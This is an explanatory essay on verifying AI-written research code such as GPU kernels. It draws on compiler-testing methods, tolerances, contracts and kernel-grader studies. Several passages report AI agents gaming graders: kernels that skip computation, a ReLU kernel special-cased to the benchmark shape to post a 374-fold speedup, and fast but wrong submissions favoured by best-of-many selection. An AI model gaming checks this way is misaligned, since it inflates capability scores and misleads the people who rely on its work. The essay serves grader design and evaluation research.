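# Checking AI-written research code with metamorphic and differential testing

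## The problem of grading fast code written by AI

Research code is the software with which machine-learning researchers train, run and study their models. Researchers tend to write it for clarity first, and engineers then put a lot of effort into making it fast. AI agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code in a loop, now do part of that optimization. The agent starts from a slow program that people trust, the reference, and produces an optimized one, the submission. An automatic procedure, the grader, then accepts or rejects the submission and measures its speed. Checking whether the submission still computes the right thing is much harder than measuring its speed, which takes little more than a clock.

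A GPU kernel is a small example of such code. It is a function that many threads of a graphics processor run at once, such as a matrix multiplication. AI models depend on kernels in both training and everyday use. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, roughly estimates the savings from optimized kernels at hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. A training script is a larger example. It loads data, runs the model on it, works out how to adjust the model's weights, and repeats this many thousands of times. An agent can speed it up by swapping in better kernels, keeping the GPU from waiting for data, or storing numbers with fewer digits.

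A speedup is worthless if the code no longer produces the same result. For example, a function that always returns zeros runs faster than any matrix multiplication but doesn't do the calculation. Subtler errors are harder to notice. A slightly wrong kernel may never crash a training run, but it makes the model a little worse, and the researcher blames the idea being tested. "The same result" must also be defined, because a fast kernel rounds differently from a slow one and two training runs rarely end with identical weights. The contract is the written statement of what a submission must preserve, on which inputs, and what it may change.

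### How a GPU runs a kernel

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 250 tasks that much of the later work builds on. One task printed in the paper is to multiply a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. The answer has 65,536 entries, each a sum of 131,072 products.

NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, part of its guide to the CUDA programming system, describes how a GPU divides such work. A program on the ordinary processor launches the kernel, which starts many threads, often millions. All of them run the same code, and each uses its own index to find its piece of the data. Threads form blocks of equal size, and within a block they execute in groups of 32, called warps. Blocks may run in any order, so a thread must not rely on results from another block.

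Every thread can read and write global memory, which is large and comparatively slow. Each block also has a small amount of fast, on-chip shared memory for its own threads. A kernel has no return value, as NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels* explains, so its numerical results leave it only through global memory. A grader that compares outputs checks only those results, not how the kernel produced them.

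The sample submission that Ouyang and colleagues print for the matrix task assigns one thread to each entry of the answer, in blocks of 16 × 16 threads. Each thread fetches all its numbers from global memory. The usual improvement is tiling, in which the threads of a block copy a 16 × 16 patch of each matrix into shared memory, multiply using those copies, and move on to the next patch. Each number the block fetches then serves 16 threads, which cuts reads from global memory by a factor of 16.

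Tiling also makes a new kind of error possible. No thread may start multiplying before the others have finished copying, and no thread may overwrite a patch that others still need. The programmer enforces this with a barrier, a point in the code that no thread of the block may pass until all have reached it. Without the barrier there is a data race, in which two threads access the same memory without synchronization and at least one of them writes, so the result can depend on timing. In NVIDIA's example, two threads in different warps exchange values through shared memory, and if the first reads before the second has finished writing, it gets the wrong value. A kernel with this fault may produce the right answer every time the grader runs it. Programmers look for such faults with a sanitizer, a tool that checks a running program for memory errors or races.

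### The standard check

KernelBench tasks supply the reference as a short program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, together with a function that generates inputs. The grader proceeds as follows:

1. It draws random inputs of the shape and number type that the task prescribes.
2. It runs the reference and the submission on the same inputs.
3. It compares the two outputs entry by entry.
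4. It repeats this with fresh random numbers until it has made five comparisons, all of which the submission must pass.
5. It times both programs, with three warm-up runs and then 100 measured ones, and divides the reference's mean time by the submission's to get the speedup.

The comparison in step 3 uses a PyTorch function, PyTorch's *torch.allclose*, which accepts two outputs x and y if every pair of entries satisfies

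|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol · |y|

The right-hand side is the tolerance, the largest difference from the reference that the grader accepts. It has an absolute part, atol, and a part that grows with the size of the output, rtol · |y|. Some tolerance is unavoidable because computers round after each addition. Adding the same 131,072 products in a different order therefore gives a slightly different sum, and much of optimization involves reordering the work.

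*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) studied KernelBench's check with the absolute and relative tolerances (atol and rtol) both set to 0.01. If the reference returns 2.00, a submission that returns 2.03 passes, because the difference of 0.03 is just under the permitted 0.0303, but one that returns 2.04 fails. If the right answer is 0.002, a submission that returns 0 passes easily, although it is off by 100%. The version of the code quoted in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) is stricter, with tolerances of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for the coarser 16-bit formats. That code multiplies the relative tolerance by the submission's output, so the permitted difference grows with the number being tested. This hardly matters at these tolerances, but a new grader may as well use the reference's output instead.

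To check whether five randomly drawn inputs were enough, Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 generated kernels on five inputs and again on 100. Fifty kernels passed on every input both times. Nineteen gave wrong values on every input, and the remaining 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. This is good evidence that a sixth input from the same source adds little, but it is not evidence that five are enough, because a kernel may have faults that no input from that source can trigger.

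The shape of the inputs, their number type, the distribution of the random values, and the tolerance all stay the same from draw to draw. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a fixed-shape check on a few samples as common to every published benchmark of this family. A fixed shape can hide errors. For example, the sample matrix kernel contains a line that stops threads from working beyond the edge of the matrix. Since 256 is a multiple of 16, the blocks fit exactly and the line has no effect. An agent could delete it and still pass, but the kernel would then go wrong on a matrix with 250 columns.

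The distribution of the test inputs matters in the same way. Du and colleagues point out that on inputs between 0 and 1, a kernel can leave out ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, without changing the output. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* added a choice of other distributions for this reason but kept the standard normal as the default. Number type matters too. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelMutate*, describe a generated network that matched its reference on 32-bit inputs but did not accept 16-bit ones.

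That refusal is a fault only if the contract promised 16-bit support. Similarly, code that handles only fixed shapes may be acceptable, since METR notes that fixed shapes are representative of some real uses of kernels, though not all. Problems arise when users expect a submission to handle cases the grader didn't test. Li and colleagues interpret a pass narrowly, to mean that the code that ran met the comparison criteria on the tested inputs.

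### Knowing the right output

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. To judge its answer of "no" for 1900, a tester has to know that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The tester can look up that rule, but there is nowhere to look up the 65,536 entries of a random matrix product.

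Ouyang and colleagues remark that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two agree on all inputs, so graders have no general way to prove that a submission matches its reference. Testers instead use partial oracles, which can judge some outputs without a full account of correct behaviour. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names differential testing and metamorphic testing as the most influential partial oracles, and compiler developers have found many bugs with both.

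Differential testing means running two implementations on the same input and treating a disagreement as a possible bug. For example, one leap-year function might implement the full rule while another only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. Both return true for 2024, but they disagree on 1900, so at least one is wrong, and the tester has to find out which. If both programmers forgot about century years, the functions would agree on 1900 and the bug would stay hidden. The standard kernel check is differential testing that assumes one implementation, the reference, is correct. It therefore inherits any mistake in the reference, and it depends heavily on someone picking inputs that expose bugs, as 1900 does here.

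Metamorphic testing checks a single program against a metamorphic relation, a known relation between its outputs on related inputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for either input. For example, sin(π − x) = sin x, so a program that computes sines must return the same result, up to rounding, at 1.234 and at π − 1.234, about 1.908. If the program computes the cosine by mistake, it returns about 0.330 and −0.330 and fails the test. But a program that always returns zero passes. A violation that rounding can't explain therefore proves a fault, while agreement rules out only the faults that would have broken that relation. For matrix multiplication, one such relation is that doubling every entry of the first matrix must double the product.

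### What a wrong verdict does to an evaluation

A false accept is a wrong submission that the grader passes, and a false reject is a correct one that it fails. One way to measure false accepts is to make mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one small fault deliberately added, and count how many the grader passes. Du and colleagues used this method and found that KernelBench's check misses about one in six detectable faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined kernels written by models instead of mutants and concluded that KernelBench overestimates their correctness rate by 31%.

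Such errors matter most when the score is used to assess the AI itself. An automated AI R&D evaluation gives an agent an AI research and development task and scores the result with a program. Developers run these evaluations to learn how much AI could speed up the development of better AI, which METR names as a key component of many companies' safety policies. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports an average speedup of 51.91× on a task to make language-model training faster, compared with 34× for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The company equates a speedup above 4× with four to eight hours of human work. Its staff also reviewed every top-scoring trial by hand, which suggests they did not fully trust the automatic score.

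A false accept inflates the measured capability, and the way evaluators compute scores can magnify the error. METR takes the best speedup among many attempts at each task, then the geometric mean across tasks. If one task in twenty has a false tenfold speedup when the true result is no gain, the average rises by about 12%. Taking the best of many attempts is more worrying, because code that skips work tends to be the fastest. METR gave most models 300 attempts per task. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-200 chance of producing a wrong but very fast program that the grader accepted, 78% of tasks would have at least one. The attempts were not independent, because METR's agent picked earlier attempts by their speedup and built new ones on them, so a false accept could become the starting point for others.

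A false reject hides a capability. METR scores a task as 1× when no attempt beats the reference, so an agent whose only good submission was correct and three times faster, but wrongly failed, gets the same score as an agent that achieved nothing. For a safety evaluation this is arguably the worse mistake, because it reassures people who ought to be concerned. False accepts are worse in training, because verdicts like KernelBench's now serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, as Du and colleagues point out, and a model rewarded for false accepts learns to write kernels that pass rather than kernels that are correct.

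Making a grader stricter so that it accepts less wrong code can easily make it reject more correct code, and each extra test uses GPU time. The practical question is how much plausible but wrong code differential testing and metamorphic relations can catch without using too much GPU time, and which faults, such as races, memory errors and skipped computation, need a different kind of check.

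## How compiler testers find wrong code, and what changes in grading

Much of the evidence for differential and metamorphic testing comes from compilers. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor runs. An optimizing compiler also rewrites the program to run faster without changing its results, which is much the same job that an agent gets with research code. When the rewriting goes wrong, the compiler may crash, which is easy to notice, or, worse, it may produce a program that runs normally but gives a wrong answer. Compiler developers call this wrong code, or a miscompilation, and it is the closest counterpart to a plausible but wrong submission.

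### Csmith: comparing compilers on random programs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. A script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares what they print. Every program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its global variables, so a mistake almost anywhere in the calculation is likely to change it. If one compiler's checksum differs from the others', the majority vote suggests that compiler is wrong.

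One of the bugs they found shows up in a three-line function. It stores 1 in x and 255 in y, using one byte for each, and returns whether x is greater than y. The type of x allows negative numbers, and the type of y doesn't. C widens both to ordinary integers before comparing them, so the test is 1 > 255 and the function must return 0. The version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 returned 1. (Misreading the byte for 255 as a signed number, −1, would give that answer.) If a random program stores the result in a global variable, the checksum from that GCC will differ from the others, so testers can detect the bug without working out beforehand that the right answer is 0.

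Comparing compilers' outputs only works if the program has a single right answer. The 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest integer, and a compiler may do anything with a program that runs into one of them. Yang and colleagues point out that several compilers treated x + 1 > x as always true but also computed the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. Two compilers can disagree about such a program without either being wrong. Csmith therefore wraps arithmetic in functions that prevent overflow, keeps track of where each pointer may point, and throws away code that it can't show to be safe. Most of the complexity in its 40,000 lines comes from meeting this requirement.

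Every compiler that Yang and colleagues tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. GCC's developers rated 25 of the bugs the team reported serious enough to hold up a release. The team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, which is reassuring because differential testing misses shared mistakes. They suggest that the wrong outputs differed because compilers use diverse internal forms to represent programs while optimizing them.

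They also measured how much of the GCC and LLVM source code their tests executed. Adding random programs to the existing test suites did not significantly increase that share, but the random programs exposed bugs the suites had missed. The number of lines a test executes is therefore a poor guide to how many bugs it will catch, and this is probably also true of tests used for grading.

### Equivalence modulo inputs: changing code that never runs

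Csmith's method needs more than one compiler, or at least more than one setting of the same compiler. In 2014 Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, introduced a way to get many tests of a single compiler out of one program. They call two programs P and Q equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if

P(i) = Q(i) for every input i in I

The programs may behave differently on any other input. The team's tool, Orion, produces such pairs as follows:

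1. It compiles P without optimization and runs it on the inputs in I, recording the outputs and which statements ran.
2. It deletes some of the statements that never ran, chosen at random. The result is Q.
3. It compiles Q at each optimization level and runs it on the same inputs.
4. It reports a bug if any output differs from the one recorded in step 1.

The deleted code can't affect the output on I. But the compiler has to produce a program that is right for all inputs, so it analyses the unexecuted code too. Deleting some of that code changes which optimizations the compiler applies and how.

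One bug that Orion found in GCC comes down to a program like this, simplified further here:

```
c = 0
for b from 4 down to -29:
    while c is not 0:              # never runs
        b = b + 1                  # Orion deletes this line
        e = (a > 2147483647 - b)
```

Since c is 0, the inner loop never runs, and the program should finish at once and print nothing. GCC compiled the original correctly because b changes inside the inner loop there, so the subtraction has to stay in that loop. After Orion deleted the line that changes b, the subtraction gave the same result on every pass through the inner loop, and GCC moved it to the outer loop to avoid repeating it. The outer loop does run, and when b reaches −1, the subtraction gives 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. GCC's own optimization had introduced this overflow, but GCC treated it as undefined behaviour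 in the source program and generated code that never stops.

The method is metamorphic testing with the compiler as the program under test. Its two inputs are P and Q, and the known relation is that the compiled programs must agree on I. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, discusses it as metamorphic testing in his blog post *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*, where he presents it as a way to work around the lack of an oracle.

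Orion has only about 1,500 lines of code, partly because a variant Q has no undefined behaviour if the original program P has none. Csmith generated the original programs for 191 of Orion's 195 bug reports. None of the original programs had triggered a bug until Orion changed them, which is a good argument for running metamorphic checks in addition to a plain comparison.

### What the bug counts include

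| Tests | Compilers | Period | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | 11 C compilers | three years, to 2011 | more than 325 reported, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC |
| Orion | GCC, LLVM | 11 months, to March 2014 | 147 confirmed, 110 of them fixed |
| Hermes | GCC, LLVM | 13 months, to 2016 | 168 confirmed, 132 of them fixed |
| All tests by the Orion group | GCC, LLVM | to December 2018 | 1,602 in total, 1,007 of them fixed |
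| NNSmith | four deep-learning systems | seven months, to 2022 | 72 found, 58 confirmed, 51 fixed |

*Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (Sun, Le and Su, 2016) introduced Hermes, which extends the method to code that does run. The group's overall total appears on UC Davis' undated *EMI Project* page, and *Testing compiler reliability using Csmith*, which Su posted to a developers' mailing list in December 2018, gives the same figures. With Csmith's bugs and about a hundred that the group found in other compilers, the sum is roughly 2,000. So "thousands of compiler bugs" is about right, but only as a count of reports. Developers marked 35 of Orion's 195 reports as duplicates, and the larger total may well contain duplicates too. The total also includes bugs other than wrong code. Of Orion's 147 confirmed bugs, 95 were wrong code, and the rest were crashes or very slow compilation.

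RISE, a group that develops software for RISC-V processors, continuously tests GCC with random C programs from Csmith and a later generator, YARPGen, because they find bugs that GCC's own test suite misses.

*NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) is closer to kernel grading. It tests deep-learning compilers, which turn a description of a neural network into fast code. It generates random networks, compiles them, and compares the outputs with those of a reference implementation, allowing for small rounding differences. Random inputs often lead to infinities or to NaN ("not a number"), which a computer returns for the square root of −1. Csmith avoids this problem by not using floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store fractions, but NNSmith had to solve it. Infinities or NaN appeared in 56.8% of the 20-operation networks it generated with PyTorch's default starting weights.

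Two correct implementations may treat non-finite values differently, so a disagreement may be a false alarm. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that such false alarms made up as much as 41% of an earlier tool's bug reports. But ignoring these cases hides real bugs. In one of their examples, the compiler gets an early step wrong and the network then raises the result to a huge power. The output is infinite, so the tester has to discard it and misses the error. NNSmith therefore searches for inputs that keep every intermediate value finite, and finds them for 98% of the networks.

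### Mapping compiler testing onto grading

Compiler testers check a compiler by giving it programs as input, while graders check a submission by giving it tensors (arrays of numbers such as vectors and matrices).

| | Csmith | Equivalence modulo inputs | Kernel grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under test | C compiler | C compiler | submission |
| Test input | random C program | program with some unexecuted code deleted | tensors |
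| Right answer comes from | other compilers, by vote | the original program, compiled without optimization | reference |
| Valid inputs | programs without undefined behaviour | variants of valid programs | inputs that the contract covers |
| Outputs must agree | exactly | exactly | within the tolerance |
| Disputes go to | compiler developers | compiler developers | nobody |

The row on valid inputs applies well to grading. If the contract doesn't specify behaviour for inputs that contain NaN, a disagreement on such an input doesn't prove there is a bug, just as a disagreement between compilers on a C program that overflows doesn't. A grader's author has to exclude these inputs or define the right behaviour for them, and compiler testers found that this took most of their effort.

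Csmith and Orion can treat any difference in output as a bug, however small, because their test programs compute with integers. A kernel grader needs a tolerance instead of exact agreement, and some faults are small enough to fall within it. NNSmith's record is therefore better evidence for kernel grading than the much larger bug counts for C compilers.

The agent could also correspond to the compiler, since it turns slow code into fast code. Its submission would then correspond to a single compiled program. Csmith's users want to know whether the compiler has bugs and don't need a verdict on each program it compiles, but a grader has to decide whether one particular translation is right. Compiler researchers call that task translation validation and treat it as a separate field from random testing.

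### Submissions can adapt to the grader

In 2011, the test programs Csmith generated contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so it missed any bugs in how compilers handled them. But nobody designs a compiler to pass Csmith, so compiler writers had no reason to do worse work in those areas than elsewhere. If a company instead paid its compiler writers for speed, on the condition that Csmith found no bugs, they could take any shortcut they liked with floating-point arithmetic.

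An agent that developers train or select against a grader is in that position. A shape that the grader never tests, or a tolerance that is too wide, lets the agent gain speed without penalty. Picking the fastest of many attempts favours submissions that exploit such gaps, whether or not the agent intends to. Yang and colleagues noticed a small version of the problem when comparing compilers by crash rate. They called that rate easy to game, because a compiler's writers could bring it to zero by removing the error messages and always reporting success.

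The faults in the compiler-testing record were all accidental. A grader is likely to catch a larger share of accidental faults than of faults in submissions optimized to pass it.

### Finding some bugs is not the same as catching most of them

A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs. A fuzzing campaign succeeds if it finds unknown bugs, however many it misses. A grader has to judge every submission, so the share of wrong submissions it catches matters, and a count of bugs found doesn't measure that share.

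Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang (2023), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers*, measured how many known bugs three fuzzers could find in the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. They collected 627 bugs that users had reported or that appeared in security advisories between 2020 and 2022, of which 257 were in functions that the fuzzers covered. They ran the fuzzers on library versions that still contained the bugs, with up to 500 tests per function. Together the fuzzers found 22 of the 257 bugs, or 8.6%. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reports that a 2025 extension of the study covered seven leading fuzzers, which together caught 6.5% of real-world bugs.

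The reasons for the misses are more useful to a grader's author than the percentage. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues sorted 367 misses by cause, counting some bugs more than once because they analysed the tools separately. The largest group was 72 inconsistent results that the fuzzers' checks did not catch. Another 46 needed a specific combination of inputs, which the tools could have generated but didn't. Forty appeared only when a program called several functions together. Others needed extreme values. One TensorFlow function crashed on an integer of about 1.7 quintillion, but two of the fuzzers never tried an integer above 1,024. The three tools had originally found 10, 8 and 4 bugs. They found 12, 12 and 14 more when the team added a simple generator of boundary values and special data types.

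The 6.5% figure does not estimate the share of wrong kernels that a grader will catch. The 2023 collection included 179 security flaws in TensorFlow, as well as memory leaks and functions that were merely slow. The fuzzers also had no trusted reference for most of what they tested, so they looked for crashes, compared a function's results on two kinds of processor, or compared functions that ought to be related. A grader with a reference should catch many of the inconsistent results that made up the largest group of misses. For faults that appear only on unusual inputs, a reference doesn't help unless someone tries those inputs.

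The low rate also fits the results of running newer tools on software that earlier tools had already tested. *Your Fix Is My Exploit* (2025) presents DFUZZ, a fuzzer that found 37 bugs in the latest versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch, 24 of which were already present in versions that earlier tools had fuzzed. Orion likewise found its bugs after developers had fixed many of those that Csmith had exposed. Code that passes a long testing campaign may still have many bugs that a different kind of test would find.

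### A grader has nobody to ask

Compiler testers report suspected bugs to the developers, who confirm them, reject them or recognize them as duplicates. Yang and colleagues also relied on developers to fix common bugs quickly, because those can hide rarer ones. If most compilers had ever agreed on a wrong answer, the team expected to notice when checking the program by hand before reporting a bug.

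A grader's verdict usually stands without such a review, so a false alarm that would have taken up an hour of a compiler developer's time becomes a false reject. Grader authors therefore have to be stricter about false alarms than fuzzer users are. They also have to settle in advance the questions that developers would otherwise answer case by case, such as whether a difference in the fifth digit is a fault, or whether it matters what the kernel does with an empty matrix.

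Automatic grading avoids some of the work of compiler testing, because a grader can reject a submission without knowing which line is at fault. A compiler developer needs a short program that shows the bug, and Le and colleagues describe shortening a failing program as a significant and time-consuming challenge. They found many inconsistencies when testing on open-source projects but managed to reduce only one to a reportable bug.

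### Why kernels are easier to test than compilers

Testers using Csmith have no ground truth, so they compare the outputs of several compilers and go with the majority. A grader can compare the agent's output with a reference instead. Yang and colleagues' finding about independent mistakes doesn't extend to the agent's code and the reference, because the agent usually reads the reference before writing its own version and may copy a mistake from it. The grader's author can partly make up for that by checking the reference against a more precise calculation.

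The range of possible inputs is also far smaller. A C compiler has to handle any valid program, while a matrix multiplication takes only two matrices, whose shapes can be described by three numbers. *The Correctness Illusion* tests a grader built around such descriptions. For each operation, the paper lists the sizes each dimension may take, including awkward ones such as 1, 3 and 1,025. The grader draws random combinations and compares the kernel's output with that of a reference that calculates in 64-bit precision. It rejected all 9 faulty kernels in the main experiment and accepted all 15 correct ones. When one more pair of kernels was added, it judged every kernel correctly on five types of GPU.

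Most of these faults were easy to trigger. Of the seven faulty kernels for which the paper gives failure counts, five failed at least 29 of 30 random tests. The other two, both versions of softmax (a function that turns scores into probabilities), failed 10 and 13. Compiler bugs are much harder to trigger. When Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through a series of GCC versions, the rate of wrong code never exceeded 0.043%. At that rate, 30 random programs would expose wrong code only about 1% of the time. A grader can therefore catch ordinary mistakes with far fewer tests than compiler testing needs, although a submission selected because it passed tests may have faults that are as hard to trigger as compiler bugs.

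The grader caught all nine faulty kernels, but nine is a small sample. The author put the faults in by hand, following mistakes that earlier work had documented in AI-written kernels, so they were not a random sample of the faults that agents produce. Even if they had been, the true catch rate could be as low as about 72%. The result also depends on the list of sizes. One of the faulty softmax kernels passed every test when the author left out the awkward sizes, so the grader caught it only because someone had decided that the kernel must handle them.

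## Deciding what the faster code must preserve

Someone first has to write a contract stating what the faster code must preserve, because testing can't determine whether, for example, a softmax kernel has to handle rows of 1,025 entries. Without a contract, the agent has to guess which properties of the reference code matter.

Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, uses the term "claim-scope gap" for choices that affect a kernel's results but appear in neither its documentation nor its tests. For example, a kernel claimed to support FP8, a family of 8-bit number formats, may use either of two formats, add up its products in 16-bit or 32-bit precision, and return 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Veit lists four kernels that all fit this claim but agree with each other only to about 1%. A grader that compared them at a tolerance of 0.00001 would report three of the four as buggy, although all four support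 FP8 as claimed.

A contract in Veit's scheme has eight parts: an identifier, the operations it covers, the permitted inputs, the required relation between the output and the reference's, the tolerance, the reference itself, a test procedure, and the pattern of failures that would reveal a violation. Each requirement gets its own contract. For a kernel that computes attention (the operation a language model uses to relate words to each other), Veit writes separate contracts for numerical accuracy, shapes and determinism. A kernel can satisfy one and violate another, for instance by returning the same wrong answer every time for a size it doesn't support. For each contract, Veit also asks for a bad implementation that passes basic tests but violates the contract. If that implementation also passes the contract's test procedure, the contract or the procedure needs revision.

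### What a contract has to settle

Input values need limits because even a trusted reference fails outside some range. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) describes a vector with two entries of 10²⁰. Its length is about 1.4 × 10²⁰, which fits in a 32-bit floating-point number, but PyTorch returns infinity because an intermediate value overflows. A kernel that avoided the overflow would be more accurate than the reference but would fail the comparison.

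If the contract covers too narrow a range of inputs, a shortcut can count as correct code. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, tested seven frontier models on KernelBench with inputs between 0 and 1. For the ReLU task, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, which is correct for positive numbers, and recorded a 374-fold speedup. This would be a legitimate optimization if the contract covered only that range. But users need ReLU to handle negative numbers too, so the contract has to include them even if the input generator never produces them.

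The contract must also name the number types, including those the kernel may use internally. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can multiply matrices much faster in TF32, a format that keeps only the first 10 bits of each number's fraction. PyTorch recommends it for networks that don't need full precision, but leaves it off by default for matrix multiplication. The contract should allow the reference the same number types as the submission, or the speedup will partly measure the difference in precision. When Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for the reference and tested more input values, the best model's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×.

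A submission may save memory by overwriting its input. This is harmless if nothing reads that input again, but in a larger program, later code may need the original values. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), an audit of kernel graders, lets submissions alter private copies of the inputs. That keeps the comparison with the reference valid, but if the contract forbids side effects, the test must also check that the copy hasn't changed. Peak memory may also be worth limiting, since Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of the best model's correct kernels used more than PyTorch did.

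Determinism makes bugs easier to reproduce, and a difference between two runs can point to a data race. But it can also slow the code down. Veit cites a measurement in which forcing identical results from the backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, cut its throughput by up to 37.9%. PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical bits across releases or platforms. Veit's contracts therefore let a kernel declare one of three levels of determinism: identical bits on every run, agreement within a small tolerance, or no guarantee.

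Training code needs gradients, which show how to adjust a model's weights. PyTorch computes them automatically for its own operations, but a custom kernel usually needs separate code to compute them. The kernel is useless for training without that code, but requiring it wastes effort if the kernel will only run trained models.

Whether the faster code may call a library depends on its purpose. A researcher who only wants fast code should welcome a call to NVIDIA's matrix library if nothing beats it, but an evaluation of kernel-writing skill has to forbid that call. Banning all library calls is usually too crude. Li and colleagues describe one task that requires a custom addition kernel, which rules out a library addition routine, and another that requires a custom matrix multiplication but permits the same routine for a final addition.

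### The dispute over shapes

*The Correctness Illusion* draws random sizes for each test, and Veit would test any kernel described as handling all sizes on some that the benchmark doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues vary the input values but keep every shape fixed, because specializing for one shape is a normal way to make a kernel fast. In their main example, GPT-5.5 merged several steps of a network with 64 channels into one kernel, with a loop written for exactly 64. Because this number is fixed in advance, the compiler can write out all 64 iterations and keep intermediate values in registers, the GPU's fastest storage. The kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, but it would silently ignore any channels beyond the first 64. Two AI models checking for cheating both flagged it, but the team reviewed it manually and judged it legitimate.

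Keeping the shape fixed also helps catch shortcuts that apply to only one shape. The ReLU kernel returned its input unchanged for a 4,096 × 393,216 matrix, the size used in the benchmark, and computed ReLU correctly for every other size. A test that changed the size along with the signs would have run the correct branch and passed.

A contract can accommodate both positions by listing the supported shapes, letting the submission specialize for them, and requiring an explicit error for any other shape, as Veit's attention contract does. The grader then tries varied values at each listed shape and checks that a few unlisted shapes raise an error. The 64-channel kernel would need only a short check to comply. Research code whose sizes change between experiments needs a much longer list, and the case for random shapes is stronger there.

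### Twelve gates applied to accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, turned Veit's taxonomy into twelve tests, which they call gates, and ran them on kernels that another team's system had already accepted. The kernels come from a public collection of 8,920 records, each ending in a Triton kernel that replaces a PyTorch module. Triton is a Python-based language for GPU kernels.

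Shah and Shrestha kept seven classes of operation, including matrix multiplication, softmax and reductions (such as sums and maxima, which condense many numbers into one), which left 3,134 kernels. They then dropped 164 with no recorded speedup, 51 whose inputs contained no floating-point numbers to vary, and 281 that failed because of the compiler or the test environment, leaving 2,638. The collection doesn't record correctness separately, so "accepted" here means that the original system recorded a speedup.

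| Gate | Requirement | Kernels that failed |
|---|---|---|
| EXC-01 | NaN and infinities appear exactly where the reference has them | 868 (34.2%) |
| CMP-01 | right on many inputs, including zeros and values near 10⁶ and 10⁻⁶ | 608 (23.6%) |
| CMP-03 | right for other batch sizes, lengths and widths | 420 (18.1%) |
| PRC-02 | keeps a 32-bit running total when given 16-bit inputs | 352 (13.8%) |
| ORD-01 | a different summing order changes the result no more than rounding explains | 351 (13.7%) |
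| PRC-01 | right in 32-bit and two 16-bit formats | 287 (11.3%) |
| EXC-02 | treats subnormals (numbers extremely close to zero) as the reference does | 238 (9.3%) |
| ORD-03 | right on an input built to expose a bad summing order | 136 (5.3%) |
| ORD-02 | identical bytes in five runs | 126 (4.9%) |
| RES-01 | output stays on the same device as the input | 45 (1.8%) |
| CMP-02 | gradients are right | did not apply |
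| RES-02 | compiled kernel fits the hardware's limits | did not apply |

Each percentage is a share of the kernels to which that gate applied. In all, 1,639 kernels, or 62.1%, violated at least one requirement.

Shah and Shrestha call EXC-01, EXC-02 and ORD-02 tolerance-free. These gates compare exact positions or bytes, so too tight a tolerance can't cause a failure. Their headline figure leaves out EXC-02, because many production kernels deliberately round subnormals to zero. They also counted as failures any kernels that reuse the memory of an earlier output, cause a GPU error or fail to run. By this count, 1,043 kernels, or 39.5%, fail whatever the tolerance.

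They also ran KernelBench's standard check on the same kernels, with tolerances of 0.01. It accepted 2,472 of the 2,638, but 1,487 of those failed the twelve-gate verifier. Only 14 kernels passed the verifier and failed the standard check. With the tolerance for 32-bit numbers cut to 0.0001, 1,263 kernels still passed the standard check and failed the verifier, so a tighter tolerance would not remove most of the disagreement.

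A verifier that was merely stricter than the standard check would also disagree with it in only one direction, so the lopsided split does not support Shah and Shrestha's conclusion that their verifier is more than a stricter version of that check. The 1,487 kernels show how much stricter the gates are, but not whether a kernel should have to pass them.

Some of their controls address that question. Seven of their own kernels passed every gate that applied, although six of the seven had been used to calibrate the tolerances. One had at first failed the shape gate because it didn't check its inputs. They added the check to both the kernel and its reference, after which the gate no longer applied to that kernel. In the end, the shape gate applied to only one of the seven, so this control provides little evidence about shapes. The verifier also rejected all nineteen kernels that they had broken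 on purpose. They ran KernelBench's own code on 1,030 of the kernels, and it gave the same result as their copy of the standard check 98.5% of the time. This makes the count of 1,487 more reliable but has no bearing on whether the gates are fair.

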